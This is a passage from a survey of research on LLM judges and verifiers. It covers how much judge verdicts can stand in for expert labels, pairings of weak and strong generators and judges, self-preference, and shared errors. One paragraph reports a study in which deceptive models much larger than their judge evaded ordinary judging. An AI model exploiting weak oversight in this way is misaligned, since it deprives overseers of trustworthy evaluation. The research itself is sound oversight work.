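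With the best weight and unlimited judge verdicts, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times that of the experts' marks alone. Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' marks, and ρ² is the share of the variation in the experts' marks that the verdicts can predict. Halving the variance has the same effect as doubling the number of labels, so the judge multiplies the value of the expert labels by

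$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues proved that when verdicts are simply right or wrong, no other unbiased method can do better from the same verdicts and labels. For model B, ρ² is about 0.009, so 400 expert labels and any number of judge verdicts give at most about the same precision as 404 expert labels alone. On yes-or-no questions where the model is right whenever the judge is right, τ can't exceed 1.125 for any judge that does better than chance.

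### Why the judge at most doubles the value of the labels

The main theorem covers any judge whose agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so τ is at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. This means the judge can replace at most half of the expert labels, however many answers it marks.

An example of the best case shows where the factor of two comes from. A model gets 95 of 100 answers right, and the judge agrees with the experts on 95 of them. The most useful judge with that agreement rate rejects all five wrong answers and five right ones. The 90 answers it accepts are all right, so having experts mark them would add no information. The only uncertainty left is in the ten rejected answers, half of which are right. An even split has a variance of 0.25, and these answers are a tenth of the total, so the overall variance is 0.025,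 compared with 0.0475 without the judge. The expert labels therefore give the same precision as 1.9 times as many labels would without the judge. As the model and the judge improve in step, this factor approaches 2.

Dorner and colleagues then calculated τ for real models. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 70B as judges, τ was below 2, often well below, for every model except Llama-2 7B, which was far weaker than the judges. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, τ with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. When GPT-4 judged Claude, the stronger model, τ was below 2 in each of the 57 MMLU subjects. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of verdicts raised τ, but it was still below 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem applies to any model and judge that meet its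 conditions.

Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using for this purpose if ρ² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Under the theorem's condition, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so a judge is worth using by this standard only if its ρ² is between 0.4 and 0.5.

### When the limit lapses

The limit no longer applies if the judge agrees with the experts more often than the model is right. Even a judge that would do badly on the test can manage this if judging is much easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues point this out, and add that a specialised judge with plenty of training data could also avoid the limit.

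The same judge saves much less expert time once models have nearly solved a test. A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones makes each expert label worth about 4.6 labels when the model is right 70% of the time. When the model is right 97% of the time, the theorem applies and each label is worth at most 2. The gain is also limited when the theorem's condition doesn't hold. If the model is right at least half the time and the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label is worth at most 4.

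### One correction for every model

Prediction-powered inference needs fresh expert labels for every model. It is tempting to measure the judge's error rates once and use them for all models, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes for cases where the rates don't change. If *p* is the share of answers the judge accepts, the model's accuracy is then

$$b = \frac{p-F}{T-F}$$

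In the yes-or-no example, *T* is 89% and *F* is 100% when measured on model A. Correcting model B's score of 85% with these rates gives an accuracy of 135%.

The results on real answers are less absurd but still inaccurate. In Fiedler's biology test, correcting both models with one set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, further from the true gap than the raw scores were. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of the true 4.8.

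*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) studied the same problem for agents, which produce long records of actions instead of short answers. It cites an analysis in which three judges recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of records but only 18–48% in the longest third. Such a judge penalises an agent for taking longer, even if the agent's identity is hidden. In a partly simulated test with four agents, even with the judge's exact average error rates, a single correction never recovered the full ranking in 250 runs. Its largest error was 24.5 percentage points, against less than 0.3 points when humans checked a random sample of each agent's records.

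### Ranking models without any ground truth

Vossler and colleagues worked out when a developer can tell which model is better without expert labels. When answers are either right or wrong, the judge's scores rank the models correctly if the judge has the same error rates for every model and accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The judge's score is then *F + b(T − F)*, which rises with *b*, so the ranking is correct even though the accuracies are unknown. The yes-or-no example breaks both conditions, because *T* differs between the two models and *F* is higher than *T*.

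If answers can also be partly right, the judge's scores may not determine which of two models is better, even with unlimited data and constant error rates. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers from each model as wrong, partly right or right, with half a point for a partly right answer.

| | Wrong | Partly right | Right | True points if the judge is perfect | True points if it fails a third of partly right answers |
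|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 30 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 55 |
| Model Y | 40 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 52.5 |

Model Y is better if the judge is perfect, and model X is better if the judge is too strict with partly right answers. The verdicts are the same either way, so deciding between them requires outside knowledge about the judge. Vossler and colleagues therefore put assumptions about the judge into a statistical model and vary them. With two weak judges and 19 models on GPQA, their estimated ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ranking, compared with 0.72 for a plain average of the scores.

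The problem remains when the judge picks the better of two answers. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that such comparisons can't separate the quality of answers from a judge's preference for elaborate ones. If every elaborate answer were slightly better and the judge's preference for elaboration were correspondingly weaker, its verdicts would be exactly as likely as before. Having the judge compare plain and elaborate versions of the same answer avoids this, because their quality is the same by design.

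Adding judges helps little here too, because their errors overlap. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that a panel of 32 models was worth only about two independent votes on language-understanding questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the nine judges' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

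*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) replaces the judge's verdict with a score for how much a model's answer helps a second, possibly tiny, model predict what other models will answer. Under certain assumptions about the models' beliefs, answering honestly is every model's best strategy. In the paper's experiments, this method detected deceptive models more reliably than an ordinary judge when the models were much larger than the judge. Ordinary judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. However, an honest answer can still be wrong, and models that share a misconception will predict each other's wrong answers well.

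## Experiments that pair generators and judges of different strength

The formulas for resampling and ranking take a judge's error rates as given. Researchers measure these rates by pairing several generators with several judges. They change one model while keeping the other fixed to see how the rates vary with the strength of each.

Song and colleagues paired generators and judges from four sizes of Qwen-2, an open model family from Alibaba, ranging from 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B) to 72 billion. These were base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each generator wrote 128 answers to every question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and each judge marked them. In the simplest method, multiple choice, the judge labelled each answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the system kept the answers for which "Correct" had the highest probability. The table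 gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Generator | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +3.4 | +8.4 | +13.4 | +24.9 |
| 1.5B | +5.2 | +5.3 | +11.8 | +21.6 |
| 7B | +4.9 | +5.3 | +4.7 | +11.5 |
| 72B | −4.1 | −1.5 | +1.0 | +2.4 |

The 72B judge raises the 0.5B generator's accuracy by 24.9 points, while the 0.5B judge lowers the 72B generator's by 4.1. Gains shrink towards the bottom of the table partly because a strong generator leaves few errors to remove. That can't explain why the two smallest judges lowered the 72B generator's accuracy. They must have tended to score its wrong answers above its right ones.

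A weaker judge can still help: the 7B judge raised the 72B generator's accuracy by one point. The method of judging also matters. When the judges reasoned in writing and then gave a score from 1 to 10, the 1.5B judge went from lowering the 72B generator's accuracy by 1.5 points to raising it by 0.7. The 0.5B judge still lowered it by 3.1. In the older Llama-2 family, a smaller judge raised the largest generator's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. All these results use the acceptance thresholds that worked best, so a developer with no answer key to choose them with might do somewhat worse.

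### A stronger generator's errors are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 15 models served as both generator and judge, which gave 225 pairs. The 4,444 problems came from 12 benchmarks: eight in mathematics, one in college-level knowledge and three in reasoning about written passages or science questions. Each model answered each problem 64 times, and the share of right answers measured its solving ability. The judges marked eight answers per problem from each generator, four right and four wrong where possible. They wrote an explanation before each verdict and had no answer key.

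A weak model fails on easy problems and a strong one mostly on hard ones, so a fair comparison of generators has to use the same problems for all of them. To measure the true negative rate, Zhou and colleagues therefore used only problems on which all 15 generators had produced at least one wrong answer, and drew one wrong answer from each generator. They measured the true positive rate the same way, using problems that every generator had solved at least once.

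The true positive rate was mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest generators, but the true negative rate fell steeply as generators improved. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Its false acceptance rates were therefore 32% and 83%, the same as those of the two separate judges in the earlier filtering example.

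That judge has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, but it is the weaker solver. It solved about 40% of one set of hard maths problems, compared with about 60% for Qwen3-32B. A developer who chose the larger model as the judge would have picked the weaker solver.

The same judge can catch one error on a problem and miss another. In one example, the problem is to find the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. The sum is even if both numbers are odd or both are 2, so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then counted the odd sums as even and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B identified the contradiction and worked out 13/18 itself. GPT-4o left out the case where both numbers are 2 and answered 25/36, in a tidy solution with no other mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B repeated GPT-4o's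 claim that both numbers must be odd and accepted the answer, although it solved the problem correctly when judging Llama-3.1-8B's solution.

To find out whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing final answers. Stronger generators made fewer of these visible mistakes. This is good evidence that their errors look different from those of weaker generators, although GPT-4.1-mini may have missed mistakes in the better-written answers.

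The true negative rate also fell with stronger generators when the judge was the much larger Qwen3-235B, and when Zhou and colleagues told the judge to solve the problem first or to check each step. It fell with two judges that reason at length before answering too, though apparently by less. Iyengar found that resetting the acceptance threshold for each generator removed most of this effect in reward models, but Zhou and colleagues' judges gave plain verdicts and so had no threshold to reset.

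### Does a better solver make a better judge?

Averaged over all problems, the models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, and the relationship was close to linear. But when Zhou and colleagues grouped problems by the share of all the models' attempts that were right, the relationship was strong only for problems of medium difficulty. On problems where 40–50% of attempts were right, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9.

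On hard problems, where 10–30% of attempts were right, better solvers were hardly better judges. Balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics and stayed flat in the other two subjects. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the very easy problems, but their accuracy as judges on these problems differed by about 10 points.

Difficulty mainly affected how often judges rejected right answers. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare results, so when their own answer is wrong they reject a right one. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The probability that the two bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because Bob chooses from six balls and two of them match the colour Alice moved. As judge, GPT-4o correctly counted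 six balls and two favourable choices, but gave the answer as 1/5 and rejected the correct solution. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a solving mistake of this kind.

A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can do worse than a coin toss when there are few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and the judge's own answer is wrong. The judge rejects every right answer, so its true positive rate is 0%. It accepts one wrong option and rejects the other, so its true negative rate is 50% if generators choose the two equally often. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these rates, is 25%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% on hard reasoning problems, some of which had three options.

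If judging ability levels off, a cheap judge may do as well as an expensive one. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B as judges and found little difference between them when the generator was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard for the generator. Judging also helped least in these cases, with a gain of at most about 10 points from either judge. On the strongest generator's answers to reasoning problems, each judge rejected fewer than half of the errors, and the 7B judge rejected slightly more than GPT-4o did. The smaller judge saves money in these cases, but a developer should probably ask whether to use a model as judge at all.

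### Judges related to the generator

Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so the judge might have missed errors because it makes similar ones. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested whether relatedness matters, using 37 open models and nine benchmarks. They measured the generation-verification gap with judges that gave plain verdicts. Across 144 pairs, the gap predicted how much resampling would help, especially when the loop could make ten attempts.

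Models gained least from judging their own answers, somewhat more from judges in their own family, and most from judges in other families. Judges that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. A model also accepted another model's wrong answers more often when the two models' solutions were more similar, as measured by a separate text-comparison program.

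Lu and colleagues suggest that recent reasoning models gain little from self-checking because they already check their work as they write. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. This difference might also explain why Song and colleagues, who tested older base models, found that larger models gained more from self-checking.

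The advantage of judges from other families may come partly from differences in strength. Outside its own family, a Qwen3 judge grades many answers from weaker generators, whose errors are easier to catch. Averaging over all the generators in other families doesn't separate the effect of family from the effect of strength. The families also overlap, because the smaller DeepSeek models in the test are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained.

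A similar problem affects claims that models miss their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, points out that a judge may accept many of its own wrong answers because it accepts most wrong answers from any model. The study gives every judge wrong answers from every generator, without showing which model wrote them, and adjusts for how lenient each judge is and how convincing each generator's errors are.

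*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) shows why the adjustment matters. GPT, Grok and Gemini models answered questions from documents with planted errors, and each then judged all three sets of answers. The GPT judge caught 78% of the errors in GPT's answers, a smaller share than in either of the other two sets. The Grok judge also caught 78% of the errors in GPT's answers, so these were probably harder to spot, rather than a blind spot of the GPT judge. The Gemini judge did best on Gemini's own answers, catching 91% of the errors. However, planted errors are the same for every generator, so this test may miss the mistakes that a model makes because of its own training.

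### Tasks with little to gain

Even a judge as strong as the generator adds almost nothing on some tasks, such as the trivia questions that Song and colleagues used. As the Qwen-2 models grew larger, their accuracy on these questions rose from 7% to 41%, but the gain from self-checking stayed close to zero.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) found a partial exception. In its controlled experiments, models could check a fact after seeing it fewer times in training than they needed to produce it. As exposure increased, they went from doing neither, to recognising right answers they could not have given, to doing both. The same three stages appeared in frontier models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. More reasoning effort didn't make these models noticeably better at checking facts overall, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

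Few models gained from self-checking on Sudoku, but those that did gained a lot. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of 288 puzzles, and filtering out the solutions it judged wrong raised that to about 26%. The three smaller Qwen-2 models solved about 2% or less and gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of marked maths in training but few checked Sudoku grids, and that the smaller models can't work out how to check a grid.

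Newer models do better. In Lu and colleagues' tests, judging helped most on tasks such as Sudoku, logic puzzles, grade-school maths and competition maths. It helped less on general knowledge, common sense, specialist science and matrix multiplication. A judge must redo much of the calculation to check a matrix product, as with the 900-digit sums in Wei's essay.

### Pairings of 2026 models

Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, tested newer models on 86 problems from AIME, a school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Each model wrote eight answers to a problem and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a right answer on only 41.9%. It recovered 36% of its sampling headroom, the most that selection could add to the accuracy of a single attempt. This implies that a single attempt was right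 about 35% of the time and that choosing among eight added about 7 points. Google's Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of its headroom. The stronger generator fell more points short of its best possible score.

A stronger judge from another family chose the right answer 3.5 percentage points more often than the generator did when judging its own answers, and a weaker judge did so 2.3 points less often. Jain concludes that an outside judge helps only if it is at least as capable as the generator. But with 86 problems, these differences amount to three problems and two, too few to establish a rule. Jain also compares the outside judges with the generator judging itself, rather than with no judge. In Song and colleagues' table, the 7B judge improved the 72B generator's accuracy, but by less than the 72B model did when it judged itself.

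Weak judges did more obvious harm on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a judge questions a generator about its answer for one or more rounds, and the system marks some answers as high-confidence based on the exchange.

| Generator | Judge | All answers right | High-confidence answers right | Difference from the remaining answers |
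|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.1% | 15.2% | −7.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 41.4% | +4.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.6% | 59.0% | +27.9 points |

With Haiku as judge, the high-confidence answers were wrong more often than the answers as a whole. According to *Trust but Verify*, Haiku challenged answers on subjects it knew a little about and accepted answers it could not evaluate at all, which tended to be on harder questions. A loop that returns the accepted answers would then return a disproportionate share of the wrong ones.

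The three rows don't show how much the judge's strength matters, because the generator also changes and the two models come from different developers only in the last row. A second comparison kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the generator on the GPQA science questions and changed only the judge. With Flash-Lite, a small Gemini model, high-confidence answers were right 6.6 percentage points more often than the rest. With GPT-5.5-pro the difference was 17.3 points, but the exchange also averaged 14.3 rounds instead of 1.9. The weak judge was useful here, so whether a judge does harm depends on the questions as well as the two models.

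### A small generator with a large judge

Pairing a weaker generator with a stronger judge avoids most of these failures and often saves money. Zhou and colleagues had two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 answer fairly easy maths problems and GPT-4o judge the answers. The 27B model was 10.3 points more accurate than the 9B model without a judge, but only 2.5 points more accurate when GPT-4o judged both. Across whole subjects, judging usually closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator. Generators that were fairly weak, but not the weakest, gained the most because they produced enough right answers to choose from and their errors were still easy to spot.

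On the same maths problems, Qwen3-4B alone was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o alone 95.2%. When GPT-4o judged Qwen3-4B's answers, 95.4% of those it accepted were right. GPT-4o wrote 193 tokens per verdict, compared with 482 per answer, so the combination matched GPT-4o's accuracy with less than half the output from the expensive model. But the error rate fell only from 6.2% for all of Qwen3-4B's answers to 4.6% for the accepted ones, which is still about three-quarters of the original rate.

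*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) varied only the judge. Small open models answered each problem four times, and the most common answer was the default. When the answers differed, a judge saw one solution for each distinct answer, without the vote counts, and checked whether its method suited the problem. A stronger judge improved on the majority vote by 5.0 points on GSM8K, 5.9 on MATH-500 and 3.5 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. When the small models judged their own answers, the results were 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points worse than the majority vote.

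The self-judging models did worse than the vote because the vote is already informative. Suppose an answer with three votes out of four is right 75% of the time and an answer with one vote is right 20% of the time, so their odds of being right are 3 and 0.25. For a judge's approval to justify choosing the single-vote answer, the judge must be more than 3/0.25 = 12 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. A judge that approves 95% of right answers can therefore approve no more than about 8% of wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the required ratios in advance and used them to predict correctly that the stronger judge would help and that self-judging would not.

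A perfect judge could have gained about 6, 12 and 18 points on the three benchmarks, so the stronger judge achieved most of the possible gain on GSM8K but only about a fifth of it on JEEBench. Much of that shortfall came from instructing the judge to fill in a structured checklist. When the same judge reasoned freely instead, it gained a further 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points, which brings JEEBench to about 70% of the possible gain. Half of the problems were altered versions that the judge had already solved while helping to build the test, which could have inflated its scores. But it also beat the vote on the original problems, by 2.8 to 6.7 points.

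The judge cannot correct some errors in this arrangement. If all four answers give the same wrong result, the system returns it without consulting the judge. If the four answers differ and are all wrong, the judge has no correct answer to choose.

A large judge can also miss errors in the answers it is given. In *SIEVE*, Kim had Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview judge answers from six small models with 2 to 31 billion parameters. On GSM8K, it rejected between 0% and 14.4% of right answers, depending on the generator, but it accepted 89.5% of the wrong answers from one of the Gemma 4 models. Current models make few mistakes on grade-school maths, so this rate may rest on a small number of answers, and any errors in the answer key would count against the judge. Even so, the rate is surprising, because Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators' errors are easier to detect. One possible reason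 is that small models have improved, and the few mistakes they still make on easy problems are the convincing ones. The judge and the generator are also related, since Google made both. Self-checking improved none of the six models on GSM8K and lowered the score of one by 15.5 points.

### What short answers leave out

Nearly all of these experiments use problems with a short answer that a program can check against an answer key. A judge can solve such a problem itself and accept whichever answer matches its own, without finding a mistake in anyone's reasoning. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, separates solving from evaluating the generator's answers by measuring how much those answers add to what the judge can do alone. The answers added less when the judge was more accurate alone. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that combining Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o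 was only 0.2 points more accurate than using GPT-4o alone. Success on short answers doesn't show that a judge could assess a design document, because two good documents may have little in common and the judge can't rely on matching.

The answer key also covers only final answers, not reasoning. If a generator makes two mistakes that cancel out, its answer counts as right. If a judge notices the mistakes and rejects the answer, its verdict counts as a false rejection, but if it overlooks them and accepts the answer, its verdict counts as correct. The error rates in these experiments therefore measure how well judges recognise right results, and they may overstate or understate how often judges are wrong about whether an argument is sound.

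Averages over a benchmark can also make a judge look better at choosing between answers than it is. Iyengar examined a judge that scored attempts to fix software issues. When a right and a wrong attempt were drawn from anywhere in the benchmark, the judge scored the right one higher 79% of the time. When both were attempts at the same issue, as they always are in a best-of-N system, it did so 75% of the time. The judge tended to give higher scores on easier issues, which helps only when the attempts are at different issues.

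Most of these studies also collect only one verdict per answer, so they don't measure how often a judge would reverse its verdict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller open judges were at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models but up to 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof again. In a resampling loop, a wrong answer that an inconsistent judge has rejected may pass if the generator produces it again.

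## Experiments on why a judge accepts a well-written wrong answer

Pairing a judge with a generator shows how often the judge accepts wrong answers, but not why. The judge may be unable to solve the problem, or it may make the same mistake as the generator. It may also favour text that resembles its own or text that is long and confident. To separate these causes, experimenters change one thing, such as the information the judge has or the author of the answer, and see whether the verdict changes.

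### When the judge can't solve the problem

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had five models judge answers to 200 questions. Forty were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and the other 160 were new business and finance questions that each took about an hour to write. Six models supplied 1,200 answers, and three analysts marked each answer. They counted an answer as wrong if any part of it was wrong, which is stricter than checking only the final result.

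Each judge also answered the questions itself, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it got right from the ones it got wrong. They measured each judge's agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows how well GPT-4o chose between a right and a wrong answer.

| What GPT-4o had for comparison | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered wrongly |
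|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A kappa of 0.16 means that GPT-4o picked the right answer roughly 58% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin.

The questions GPT-4o failed may be harder to judge for other reasons, so the difference between the columns doesn't prove that the judge's ignorance lowers agreement. Showing the judge the expert's answer is better evidence, because it restores most of the agreement while changing only what the judge knows. Some of the gain may be artificial, since the analysts worked from the same expert answers.

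All five judges did much worse without a reference answer on questions they couldn't solve, so this cause affects both weak and strong judges, though strong judges have fewer such questions. When given expert answers to compare against, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more closely than GPT-4o did when given answers written by models. Qwen's advantage came from the hard questions. On the questions that each judge had answered correctly, GPT-4o with its own answer was ahead, by 0.86 to 0.78.

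The reference answer has to be right. Zheng and colleagues had used reference answers from GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 of them and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. For example, a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) has an area of 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error, got zero and concluded that there was no triangle. Judges given a wrong reference rejected many right answers, and some did worse than when given an unrelated reference or none. GPT-4o answers that people had checked worked nearly as well as references written by experts, so a developer may be able to pay people to check reference answers instead of writing them.

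To build *JudgeBench*, a hard test for judges, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions on which it gave both right and wrong answers. They expected that a model that can't reliably solve a question would also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They made 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Judges saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as an error. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing.

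One of the questions is how many bits a noisy channel can carry when its output power, signal plus noise, is limited to 2 units. The noise power is 1, so the signal power is also 1, and the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. The wrong answer uses the same formula but treats 2 as the power of the signal alone, which gives 0.79 bits. Its arithmetic is correct, so a judge that checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

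### Two measures of the link between solving and judging

Researchers disagree about how closely a model's ability to judge answers is tied to its ability to solve the questions itself. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B, as judges of answers from three mostly weaker generators. Its results appear similar to those of Krumdick and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level exam questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 91% as a judge on questions it had answered correctly and 35% on the rest.

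However, the score was F1, which combines the true positive rate with the share of accepted answers that are right. F1 falls when the generator gets fewer questions right, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones for both easy and hard questions. Its F1 is 89% if the generator is right on 80 of 100 easy questions, but 46% if the generator is right on 20 of 100 hard ones.

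Lin and colleagues found that most judges did well on right answers and badly on wrong ones. Whether the answer was right affected a judge's accuracy more than whether the judge could solve the question, and solving and judging were only weakly correlated across questions. The judges were also too lenient. On average, the share of answers they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. Size did not make them stricter. The excess was 22 points for Mistral Large 2 and 17 for the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

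In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models twice, once by how good their answers were and once by how well they judged other models' answers. The two rankings were strongly correlated, at 0.84 on one set of instructions, 0.94 on another and 0.97 on a third.

GPT-4o supplied the ground truth for both rankings, so a model that shared its preferences would do well in both. The study also measured GPT-4o's preferences rather than the correctness of the answers. On the sets with correlations of 0.84 and 0.97, Liu and colleagues discarded more than half of the comparisons because GPT-4o's preference changed with the order of the answers. The correlation was much lower when they included those comparisons.

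Both findings can still be true. Suppose one model solves 80% of problems and judges 80% of answers correctly, and another manages 60% at each. Ranking the models by solving or by judging gives the same order, but the answers a model misjudges may be unrelated to the problems it can't solve. A developer can therefore use solving ability to choose between judges, but it may be a poor guide to whether a particular verdict is right.

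Krumdick and colleagues did find a strong link on individual questions. Every pair in the table above contained one right and one wrong answer, so the mix of right and wrong answers can't explain the link there. Their result may differ from that of Lin and colleagues because Lin and colleagues mostly used weak generators. Zhou and colleagues found that weak generators' mistakes are often visible without solving the problem.

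Lin and colleagues suggest having the judge compare each answer with its own answer. This raised the correlation between how well models solve problems and how well they judge answers by 0.35 on average, which makes solving ability a better guide when choosing a judge. But in the experiment with GPT-4o, the judge's own answer helped on questions it could solve and hurt on those it couldn't.

### Mistakes that generator and judge share

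A judge that works out the answer itself will still confirm a wrong one if it makes the same mistake as the generator. Kim and colleagues found a 60% overlap between models' wrong answers, which suggests that this happens often.

To study the effect of shared mistakes on judges, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a measure of how alike two models are. Plain agreement doesn't work, because two models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Their measure, called CAPA, is

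$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c_obs* is the observed agreement and *c_exp* is the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For example, two models might each be right on 80% of four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 64% and would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, so the expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also captures near-misses.

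Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama-3.1-70B scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

Models similar to the judge might score well because they are accurate, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and score was 0.60 to 0.65 for the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and 0.35 to 0.45 for the three with 70 billion or more. Similarity therefore seems to affect both weak and strong judges, but weak ones more.

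Using a stronger judge may not solve the problem. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Replacing both models with better ones could therefore make each verdict less sensitive to similarity but increase the number of mistakes the two models share. The evidence is correlational, because no one knows how to make a model less like its judge without changing how capable it is. Similar models may also write alike, and the judge could be responding to the shared style.

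### When a model reads its own answer

A model that judges its own answers has the same blind spots as the generator, and it may also miss errors that it would catch in someone else's text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply and let the model continue. Some errors were as simple as "one plus one is three". Many models corrected the user but continued from the same error in their own reply.

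The "blind spot" in this test is the relative drop in corrections. If a model corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages and 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. Because Tsui planted the errors to keep the text identical in both places, this average doesn't measure how many of their real mistakes models miss.

Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made on their own and failed to correct. When these mistakes appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The fresh-context reviewer that Anthropic recommends should therefore catch some errors that a model misses in its own reply, but perhaps not many if the reviewer is the same model.

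The blind spot seems to come from training, since ordinary training examples almost never show a writer correcting a mistake, while the examples that reasoning models produce are full of corrections. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training one small model on 5,306 examples, many with corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the problem matters less for current models than for the older ones in the main test. A separate judge doesn't have this problem because it reads the generator's answer as someone else's text.

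### A preference for familiar text

A model that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be better. Suppose a judge's answer is better than a rival's in 80 of 100 comparisons, and the judge picks its own answer in 72 of those 80 and in 8 of the other 20. It picks its own answer 80 times, which matches the number of times that answer is better, but 8 of those picks are wrong. A loop needs to avoid these 8 errors, which the overall rate doesn't show.

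*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measures how often a judge chooses its own answer when that answer is the wrong one. In one set of tests, Llama-3.2-3B did so 52% of the time and the much larger Llama-3.3-70B 82% of the time. In another set, both did so about 44% of the time. Strong judges can therefore be at least as likely as weak ones to choose their own answers when those are wrong, although they make fewer mistakes.

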